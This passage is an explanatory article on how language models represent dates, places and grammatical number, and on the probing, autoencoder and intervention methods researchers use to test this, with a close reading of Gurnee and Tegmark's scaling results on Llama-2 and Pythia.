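# How representations of time and abstract structure emerge in neural networks as they grow

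## What does it mean for a network to represent time or an abstract pattern?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which engineers tune by training it on examples. As it processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, and patterns in those numbers often carry information that no one labelled, such as the year a person died or whether a noun is plural. Researchers call such a pattern a representation. They want to know which properties a network learns to represent when it is trained only to predict text, symbols or rewards, and whether those representations appear or improve as networks grow.

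### What a language model computes

A network computes in stages called layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a basic layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by a table W, adds a second list b, and passes each result through a fixed function σ (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). The entries of W and b are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The layer's output, called the activation, is a list of numbers that changes with the input. Each number in that list is a neuron.

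A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The usual design is the transformer. A small transformer, Pythia-70M, has about 70 million parameters, and Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, follow a phrase through it. "The man I saw yesterday" splits into five tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,304. The model swaps each token for a vector of 512 numbers, and that vector is the start of the token's residual stream: a running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. In symbols,

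r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where r(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention block and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Attention is the only place where information crosses from one token's stream to another's. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a weighted sum: at each position, the block gathers material from the current token and the ones before it, with larger weights on some tokens than on others. After the last layer (Pythia-70M has six) a final table of weights turns the stream at the last token into one score per vocabulary item, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

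To continue the phrase with "is" rather than "are", the model needs the grammatical number of "man" at the position of "yesterday", three tokens later. Solinsky and Pakhomov first guessed that some pattern in the stream of "man" marks it as singular, and that an attention block at "yesterday" puts a heavy weight on "man" and copies a version of this pattern across. The final table would then give singular verbs a higher score wherever the pattern is present. This guess needed correcting, as explained below.

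To train a model, engineers start with random weights, run the model over a very large body of text, and after each batch adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The penalty for each token is its surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. As Levine explains, the average penalty equals the gap between the model's distribution and that of human writing, plus a constant that no model can reduce because human writing is partly unpredictable. Chat assistants go through further training, but most of the evidence on representations of dates and grammar starts from next-token prediction.

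No term in that penalty refers to a noun, a plural or a year, so training doesn't explicitly teach such a model what a year is. Does the model learn to encode years anyway, and does it encode them better as it grows?

A language model might learn to represent time because doing so would help it predict text. For example, if a sentence gives a song's title and singer and breaks off at "was written in 19", a model whose activations carry the song's approximate date will put more probability on the right digits, which lowers its training loss. But a model could also memorize a huge number of associations between particular titles and digits without representing a timeline. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) contrasts these two possibilities. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Llama-2, a family of models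 that Meta released in 2023, and recovered approximate dates from the activations with a simple linear formula. How accurate those dates are, and how much of them could be recovered just by counting neighbouring words, are separate questions.

### Three kinds of time

Gurnee and Tegmark study time as a kind of knowledge about the world, such as when Cleopatra died, when a film came out, or which of two events came first. A model could hold this knowledge in much the same way as it holds the locations of cities.

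A model may also need to represent its own place in time, such as what year it is now or how long a conversation has lasted. A model that puts every Roman emperor in the right century may still have no usable representation of either. Unlike the date of an emperor's death, today's date can't be learned from the training text, which stops at some date while people go on using the model for months or years afterwards. The prompt often gives no hint of when it was written.

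Time can also mean sequence, or what comes later in the model's own output. At each position, a transformer outputs only probabilities for the next token. Writing a couplet would still be easier if the activations already represented the rhyme word several tokens before the model had to produce it. Next-token training can reward this indirectly, because attention makes the activations at one position available to every later one. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly argue that training favours activations at a name that suit whatever question might come next, so they may represent a date before the text calls for one.

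Evidence that a model represents one of these kinds of time is weak evidence that it represents the others. A good internal timeline of history does not show that a model keeps track of the present, and neither ability shows that it plans its words in advance.

### One code for many cases

An abstract representation encodes a property the same way across different inputs, wordings or contexts. For example, a model could handle English plurals noun by noun, with one pattern that links "dogs" to "are" and "bark", another that links "keys" to "are" and "open", and so on. Or it could represent the plural abstractly, with a single pattern that "dogs", "keys" and thousands of other nouns share, and a single rule that links this pattern to plural verbs. Both designs produce correct sentences with common nouns, so correct grammar on those nouns doesn't show which one a model uses.

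Teaching a model new nouns might show whether it represents singular and plural as an abstract pattern. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) studied the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both images and text. They took 500 nouns and their plurals, averaged the vectors of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction in the vector space, with singular nouns towards one end and plural nouns towards the other. They then added two invented words, the singular and plural names of a made-up creature, and gave each a random starting vector. They trained only these two vectors, using pictures of one creature or several. The captions were identical apart from the new word, so only the pictures showed whether it was singular or plural.

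The new words took on positions along the existing singular-plural direction. Over 50 training runs on the 2-billion-parameter model, the new singular moved an average of 0.164 towards the singular end, and the new plural 0.118 towards the plural end. Both shifts were larger than when Studdiford and Misra taught the words through sentences whose verbs revealed the number (0.088 and 0.051). In sentences unlike the training captions, both models then preferred the correct verb form more often than chance, though less reliably than for real nouns. They made more errors as more nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. These results are hard to explain if the models represent number separately for each noun, because a new noun would then have no shared direction to move along. The evidence comes from two fairly small models of one family, in one language.

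A code can be more or less abstract, and one has to say what it is abstract across. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a pattern in Pythia-70M that seemed to mark only plural nouns for humans, such as "children", and another that affected the verb only when other words stood between it and the subject. When they removed the plural patterns from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs, but the corresponding singular patterns had less effect. They take this as a sign that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, so the "singular" mark in their opening guess was probably the wrong one to look for. They report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words, relies on one code for the number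 of nouns and a separate one for the number of verbs, so its code is abstract across nouns but not across parts of speech.

Dates raise the same issue, because a model might place people along one continuous line of years or have a separate yes-or-no pattern for each century. In the second case, a researcher's formula could combine the patterns into a timeline that the model itself lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this concern about maps, where a formula could estimate latitude from a separate pattern for each country.

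Researchers use "feature" to mean a direction that represents one interpretable property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Levine gives the example of five features in two dimensions, spaced 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are active together, a reading of either gives 1.31 instead of 1. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

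### Information that is present and information that matters

Suppose a researcher records a network's activation at the last token of "The keys on the table". If a weighted sum of the activation's values is reliably high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, the researcher has decoded grammatical number from the network. The weighted sum is a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations. If the researcher then adds a fixed vector to the same activation and the probability of "are" rises relative to "is", this intervention shows something about how the network uses its activations. Levine, who gives this example, stresses that the probe and the added vector are different mathematical objects and that getting from one to the other requires extra assumptions.

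Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a researcher can extract it but the model doesn't use it. A property must be extractable for the model to use it, but extracting it doesn't show that the model does. At every layer of BERT, they could almost perfectly decode whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural. To test whether BERT used this information, they erased it from the activations and checked whether the model then failed to choose the right verb form. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M have no effect on the verb when altered.

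Successfully decoding dates would likewise leave open whether a model uses that information. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this and add one small intervention. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they held a single date-sensitive neuron at chosen values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. In all three cases, this could change the decade the model predicted. This is good evidence that the neuron matters for such sentences, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the whole timeline a probe can recover.

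### Emergence and scale

In this literature, a structure is "emergent" in a weak sense if it appears without anyone having trained for it directly, and in a strong sense if small networks lack it and large ones have it. Studdiford and Misra use the weak sense when they describe a general code for number as growing out of many individual examples. Researchers dispute whether the changes described by the strong sense are ever sudden. Pythia-70M's plural features are emergent in the weak sense, because nobody trained the model on a plural feature. But if a model of 70 million parameters already has them, and models of 2 and 8 billion behave similarly, nothing about the plural is emergent in the strong sense over that range.

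Anyone who claims that something improves with scale also has to say which quantity grew. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the number of training steps (updates to the weights), or compute, the total arithmetic spent on training. These usually grow together. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) kept a transformer at about 142,000 parameters and varied only how long it trained, up to 10 million steps in most runs. Since every step used a fresh batch of 64 sequences, data and compute rose in proportion to the steps. His finding that internal representations improved smoothly for most of training therefore applies to steps, data and compute together, at one model size.

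Comparisons between published models can mix the quantities in less obvious ways. Gurnee and Tegmark tested Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Pythia at six sizes up to 6.9 billion. The smallest Llama-2 and the largest Pythia are almost the same size, but Llama-2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion. Gurnee and Tegmark could decode places and dates much better from Llama-2 than from Pythia, and they suspect that the difference in training data explains the gap. If they are right, a chart that plotted all nine models against parameter count would make an improvement from more training data look like an effect of size.

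## How can researchers tell what a network represents?

Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes, the simplest tool for reading activations, to get the scores they compared across Llama-2 and Pythia. Only an intervention can test whether a model uses what a probe finds.

### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe for dates, a researcher runs a list of names through the model and saves the activation at the last token of each name, at one layer. These activations form a table A, with one row per name. The known years form a column Y. The probe is a column of weights W, one for each number in an activation, and its predictions are AW. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty, λ, on the squared size of the weights. The solution is

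W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and three events from 1900, 1950 and 2000 produced (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The formula has no constant term, so one first subtracts the averages, which are (2, 1/3) for the activations and 1950 for the years. The rows become (−1, −1/3), (0, 2/3) and (1, −1/3), and the years become −50, 0 and 50. AᵀA then has 2 and 2/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and AᵀY is (100, 0). With λ = 0, the weights are 100/2 = 50 and 0. Adding the averages back gives

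year = 1850 + 50 × first coordinate

which is exactly right for all three events. With λ = 2, the first weight would shrink to 100/4 = 25, and the predictions would be 1925, 1950 and 1975. The penalty pulls predictions towards the average, but it also makes the weights depend less on accidents of the training names.

The perfect fit means very little here, because a formula with two weights and a constant can match any three years on these activations. If someone swapped the last two labels, making the years 1900, 2000 and 1950, the formula 1875 + 25 × first coordinate + 75 × second coordinate would fit just as well. Llama-2's activations have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, so a probe could match arbitrary years for thousands of names. Researchers therefore score a probe on names left out of the fitting. Information can still leak between the two sets. An artist's songs tend to cluster in time,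 so Gurnee and Tegmark put all of an artist's works in the same set.

### How a good score can mislead

Suppose four people died in 1810, 1890, 1910 and 1990, and a model's activations reveal only the century of each death. A probe's best predictions are 1850 for the first two people and 1950 for the other two. Each prediction is off by 40 years, so the squared errors total 4 × 40² = 6,400. Guessing the overall mean, 1900, for everyone gives errors of 90, 10, 10 and 90 years, and the squared errors total 16,400. R² is therefore 1 − 6,400/16,400 = 0.61, high enough to suggest a fairly good timeline even though the activations contain no order within either century and the order of the two centuries came from the labels.

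A coarse code for time can reach a higher R² when the dates span a longer period. If deaths fell evenly across n centuries, a predictor that used only the century would reach R² = 1 − 1/n². The historical figures in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset span 30 centuries, for which this formula gives 0.999. Their deaths aren't evenly spread, but a high R² over three thousand years is still compatible with a very coarse code.

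The easiest check is to compute R² separately within each century. In the example above it would be zero. Another is to leave a whole group out of the fitting. If a model has an unrelated yes-or-no pattern for each century, a probe fitted without anyone from the 1800s has no basis for placing them between the 1700s and the 1900s. Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole centuries, decades, countries and US states. For held-out countries and states, the probes tended to get the direction right but not the exact position. The researchers consider this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of yes-or-no patterns that cut across borders and decades could produce the same result.

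Researchers can also shuffle the labels within each group and fit a second probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will correct that run's answer. Copying activations from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper reports that all 50 probes beat versions trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. For dates, researchers could shuffle the years among people of the same century. A probe that detects only the century would do no better than one trained on the shuffled years.

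### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so some of its success may come from what it learned in training rather than from what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word from its activation and memorizing its label.

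A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what ELMo represents, because the probe does nearly as well on the random labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy.

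Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but much less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control is too unlike language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. A low control score may therefore show only that the probe is bad at memorizing words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total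 includes the bits needed to describe the probe, and a probe that works by memorizing needs many of them.

Many papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across all the examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted inputs into three classes on 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and about 0.33, or chance, with shuffled ones. This rules out lopsided classes and some fitting faults as explanations. But a probe that reads only the century would also pass this control, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and centuries. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a probe on randomly compressed activations and a probe on word features alone. For dates, static word embeddings can serve as a similar baseline.

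Another useful baseline is an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Its activations still differ from one word to the next, so a probe trained on them might learn that names ending in "-us" are often Roman. Only the amount by which a probe does better on the trained network can reflect what that network learned in training.

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only a small number of the activations' principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Dates play no part in choosing these directions, so if a few of them are enough to recover dates, time must account for a noticeable share of the variation among names. The probes needed fewer components to predict the order of events accurately than to predict their years. Gurnee and Tegmark take this to mean that the model has its own time scale and that the probe needs extra weights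 to convert it to calendar years. The test can't separate time from things that vary with it, such as the language a name comes from.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a property. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that place in the network. The information may be at another token or layer, or in a nonlinear form.

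### Comparing two sets of activations

Researchers can compare networks without labelling any property at all. They run the same inputs through both, and for each network make a table of how similar every pair of inputs is. They then compare the tables. In a common version, centred kernel alignment, the entry Kᵢⱼ is the product of the centred activations for inputs i and j in one network (multiply them number by number and add up), and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the other network. The score is

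CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

and it runs from 0 to 1. The two networks can have different widths, since only the tables have to match in size. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves its table unchanged, so two networks that store the same information along different directions can still score 1.

Researchers can't tell from a high score which properties the networks share. If a second network keeps only the first coordinate of the three activations in the probe example (1, 2 and 3), the score is 0.95, even though the second coordinate is completely lost. Directions with a lot of variation affect the score most, but a property that matters for behaviour may vary little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites recent work that found this kind of evidence fragile.

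### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only the property that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that looks for features without being told what they are. It rewrites an activation h in two steps:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

Here z is a long list of feature strengths, σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is an approximate copy of h. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few features. Each column of W_out is the direction that one feature adds to the copy. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, an autoencoder with eight times as many features has 32,768 features. The λ penalty tends to make active features look weaker than they are. One common variant drops it and keeps only the k strongest features at each token, with k often between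 32 and 150.

A transcoder uses the same pair of equations, but h is the input to a feed-forward block and the target is the block's output. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs an activation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoders to study Qwen-3, a family of open language models.

Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely. They find these tokens by multiplying the feature's output direction by the model's final table of weights. If the texts are about bookkeeping and the promoted tokens include "accountant", a reasonable label is "accountant". The label is still a guess, and the texts that activate the feature most may poorly reflect what it does when it is weakly active.

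Researchers can then join features into a feature circuit, a diagram of how the features influence one another on one prompt. In the simplest case, the strength of a link is the source feature's activation times the match between the direction it writes and the direction the next feature reads. If the source has an activation of 2 and the match is 0.5, it adds 1 to the next feature's input. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Hanna and Ameisen drew a circuit in which accounting features feed into features that promote "an". The link strengths are exact only if researchers freeze the model's attention weights and normalization (the rescaling of activations between blocks) at their values for that prompt, so the circuit doesn't explain why the attention weights took those values.

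The copies are also imperfect. Barez and colleagues describe a test on an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced the output of every feed-forward block with a reconstruction from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

According to Barez and colleagues, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. So the absence of a feature from one autoencoder is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

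Sparse autoencoders are also poorly suited to capturing anything that unfolds over a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) show in *Priors in Time* that the usual training objective amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at other tokens. Yet in the two models they measured, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. They propose an autoencoder that first predicts as much of the activation as it can from the context, then extracts sparse features from the remainder.

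### Changing the activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes something and checks what breaks. A researcher can set a feature to zero, or erase the direction w that a probe has found:

h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where h·w is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the two-number example, erasing the first coordinate turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), and the probe outputs 1850 for every event. If the model then gets worse at questions about dates, the direction probably mattered. If nothing changes, the model may still use dates, because it may store a second copy elsewhere. Damage can mislead too, since erasing one direction may harm other information that overlaps with it.

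To steer a model, researchers compute a direction v, often the average activation for one kind of input minus the average for another, and add αv to the activation, where α sets the strength. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction can influence the model. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, because a large α can push activations to values that no real text would produce.

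Repeating an intervention on random neurons or features helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. Gurnee and Tegmark held their date-sensitive neuron at chosen values and did the same to nine other neurons from the same layer. Hanna and Ameisen zeroed planning-related features and, separately, multiplied them by five. Zeroing random features sometimes did harm too, but boosting random features didn't improve the model's answers, so the boosting result is stronger evidence. They also repeated the boost with all other features frozen, which showed how much of the effect depended on later features.

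A third option, activation patching, swaps activations between inputs. Suppose a model gives past-tense verbs a probability of 0.9 after "In 1960 there" and 0.1 after "In 2040 there". The researcher runs the 2040 prompt but replaces the activation at "2040" with the one recorded at "1960". If the probability of a past-tense verb rises to 0.7, the swap has recovered (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 75% of the difference. Patching has an advantage over steering because the model really produces the pasted values. But a whole activation carries everything the model has computed at that token, so a successful swap shows where the relevant information is but not which part of the activation holds it.

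Distributed alignment search narrows this down by learning which part to swap. For a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

which replaces the base activation's position along u and leaves everything else alone. With u = (1, 0), a base of (2, 1) and a source of (3, 0) give (3, 1). Training adjusts u until the swaps change the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

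van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this method on OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They looked for one direction that carries the year in prompts such as "In 1960 there" and determines the tense of the next verb. In 86% of their pairs the two prompts called for different tenses, so a swap that did nothing would still have scored about 14%.

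The search learns its direction, so it might find one that works by chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a network with random weights and also tried randomly chosen directions in the trained network. Neither worked. They also found that, in early layers, four-digit numbers that weren't years could be used in place of years, so the direction in those layers may encode something broader than calendar time. These controls matter even more when researchers allow nonlinear mappings. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a random network to the hypothesis under test.

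Agreement between methods is reassuring, but the methods may not be independent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximated activations for simple sentences by multiplying a vector for each word with a vector for its role (subject, verb or object) and summing the results. This distinguishes "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", which a plain sum of word features can't do. They also used the fitted formula to build probes, sparse autoencoders and activation swaps that worked about as well as the standard versions. If one structure underlies all of these methods, success with two of them is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

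### Comparing models of different sizes

Larger models have wider activations, so probes trained on them have more weights. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 8,192 weights per predicted quantity, against 4,096 for the 7-billion one. Scoring on held-out names removes the benefit of memorizing the training names, but the wider probe can still combine more patterns, such as patterns for professions or countries that happen to go with certain periods. Researchers can compare models more fairly by using the same number of principal components for each, or by reporting each model's margin over its own control task and over an untrained network of the same width.

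Larger models have often trained on more text too, so differences between them and smaller models may not come from size alone. This problem affects comparisons of Llama-2 with Pythia, but not comparisons of sizes within Pythia, because all Pythia models trained on the same data.

The choice of layer can also bias the result. Pythia-70M has six layers and the largest Llama-2 has 80, so layer 5 is near the end of one and near the start of the other. Researchers can compare models at the same relative depth, but the best depth may differ between them. Reporting each model's best layer gives the deeper model more chances to score well by luck, unless researchers choose the layer using one set of names and report the score on another.

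Researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder or transcoder for each model, which makes models of different sizes harder to compare. If a concept appears only in the larger model's features, the reason may be a better autoencoder rather than a difference between the models. Some model sizes also lack these tools. Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, so they could test the 32-billion-parameter model only on its behaviour.

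Larger models also tend to have learned about more people, places and events. Suppose a probe outputs exactly the right year for every person a model has learned about, and the average year for everyone else. If the small model has learned about 60% of the people and the large one 90%, and the rest are otherwise typical, R² will be 0.6 for the first and 0.9 for the second, although their timelines are equally precise. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced this problem by leaving out obscure names, but the remaining names may still include people only the larger model has learned about. To compare precision alone, researchers could measure the probes' errors only on people whose dates both models give correctly when prompted.

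## Do larger language models encode dates and places more accurately?

Probes recover dates and places more accurately from larger language models than from smaller ones in the same family, at least up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study, whose models are now several generations old. Later research has mostly examined the shape of a model's representation of time and whether the model uses it, and has rarely varied size alone.

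### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three of things with dates. For the world and US lists, they took places such as cities, lakes and buildings from DBpedia (a database drawn from Wikipedia) and census data. They dropped places that few people live in or look up. The New York City list came from city records and includes schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The list of historical figures contains the best-known people who died in each decade, up to 350 per decade. The entertainment list pairs songs, films and books with their creators, as in "Stephen King's It". The last list contains *New York Times* headlines about current events.

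About a quarter of the world place names ended in a state or province. Because the probes used the activation at a name's last token, the researchers put the state or province first, changing "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County".

The table gives R² on held-out names for linear probes on the three sizes of Llama-2, 60% of the way through each model's layers.

| List | Names | Range | 7B | 13B | 70B |
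|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 1000 BC–AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment (release date) | 31,321 | 1950–2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 2010–2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |
| World places | 39,585 | whole world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | mainland US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | one city | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

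Every score rises with the number of parameters. If the entertainment releases were spread evenly over the 70 years, a score of 0.788 would mean a typical error of about nine years, and 0.885 an error of about seven.

The gains from 7 to 70 billion parameters are largest for headlines (0.18) and New York places (0.14), and smallest for world places (0.03) and historical figures (0.05). Size seems to help most with obscure facts, which few texts mention, though the easy lists also had less room to improve. As a share of the variance that the 7-billion-parameter model left unexplained, the gain is 46% for entertainment, 42% for headlines and 18% for New York places, the lowest of the six lists.

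A bigger problem with the New York result is that the spelling of the names alone predicts the locations about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model does. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) used counts of sequences of two to four characters and reached an R² of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The 70-billion-parameter model scored within that range and the 7-billion-parameter model scored below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, so the larger model may score higher just because it preserves more of this text at the last token. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that big enough models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities, but these scores are poor evidence that Llama-2 had begun to do so.

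The evidence for the other maps is stronger. Spelling alone gave 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places, and the Llama-2 probes explained 63% to 77% of what spelling did not. Other simple baselines can also score well. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that static word embeddings reach up to 0.57 on the historical figures.

### Parameters or data?

The scores also rose with size across the six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models within each family trained on the same amount of text, so more text can't explain the rise. The rise could come from the added parameters or the extra compute used to train them.

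Llama-2 scored so much higher than Pythia that Gurnee and Tegmark ran the rest of their tests on Llama-2 only. Their explanation, that Llama-2 trained on nearly seven times as much text, is plausible, but they didn't test it. The two model families also differ in their training texts and in how they split text into tokens. A cleaner test would probe checkpoints of a single model as it trained on more text, with the parameter count fixed.

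Training on a lot of text per parameter isn't enough by itself to make a model encode dates well. The smallest Pythia model saw about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the largest Llama-2 model about 29, but the Llama-2 model encodes dates far more accurately.

The published scores also don't show whether the larger model does better because it dates works more precisely or just because it has learned about more of them.

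A second measure from the same study gives some reason for caution about world places. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. This proximity error accounts for a 500-kilometre miss mattering more on the crowded US east coast than in Siberia. Averaged over countries, it was 0.071 for both the 7-billion and 70-billion models. The larger model's higher R² may therefore come from a few countries with many names, or from fewer very large misses. For entertainment, the error fell from 0.147 in the smaller model to 0.105 in the larger one.

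### How the information builds up

The probes' scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Modell (2026) found the same pattern in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* when he re-probed Llama-2-7B with the entertainment and US lists. This pattern fits earlier evidence from factual recall research that feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

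The plateau may depend on the task. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) probed fine-tuned models that had just read a description of a place and a request for its coordinates. In most settings the error kept falling until near the final layer. The models had to give the coordinates next, so the late layers would be computing the answer, whereas the prompts in Gurnee and Tegmark's study usually didn't ask a question.

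Putting "What was the release date of" in front of a title made almost no difference to the scores. This supports the researchers' view that a model computes such facts whenever it reads a name, in case they are useful later. But putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount. Writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less, perhaps because capitals break a familiar name into unfamiliar tokens. For headlines, the scores improved when the researchers added a full stop and read the activation there, which suggests that the model summarizes the sentence at its final punctuation.

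They also compared the linear probes with nonlinear ones that had a hidden layer of 256 units. The nonlinear probes never raised R² by more than 0.02, and on headlines with the 7-billion-parameter model they did much worse (0.467 against 0.564), probably because they overfitted. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, therefore recovers nearly all the date information that these nonlinear probes do.

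### A line, a curve or a set of periods

The years may still lie along a curve in the activations rather than a straight line. An ordinary probe looks for a weighted sum of the activations that matches the year. Modell's method looks for every smooth function of the year that some weighted sum can match, such as one that is high in the 1980s and low before and after. A weighted sum can match that function if the years lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, but along a straight line it can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat.

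Using 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, he found that the function of the year that could be read most accurately from Llama-2-7B was very close to the year itself. Several other functions were also readable. Together they traced a curve, and weighted sums of them could separate the decades, but only roughly. On held-out works, the five functions that picked out periods had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

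This resembles a guess by Gurnee and Tegmark, who suspected that models place each item relative to a mesh of reference points, with coarse and fine levels, and that larger models have more points and finer levels. Modell studied only the 7-billion-parameter model, so the part about size remains untested.

Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with held-out periods are some evidence that the models don't represent dates as a set of unrelated labels. When they left out a century of historical figures, the proximity error for that century rose only from 0.129 to 0.133 on average in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.115 to 0.119 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Leaving out a decade of entertainment raised it from 0.105 to 0.122 in the larger model. The errors were larger for held-out places. Leaving out a country more than doubled the larger model's error, from 0.071 to 0.164, and for a left-out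 New York borough the error reached 0.433, not far from chance.

Predicting a missing century is easier than it looks, though, because the centuries before and after it are usually known. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested what happens beyond the known dates. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search. They subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts by their position along it.

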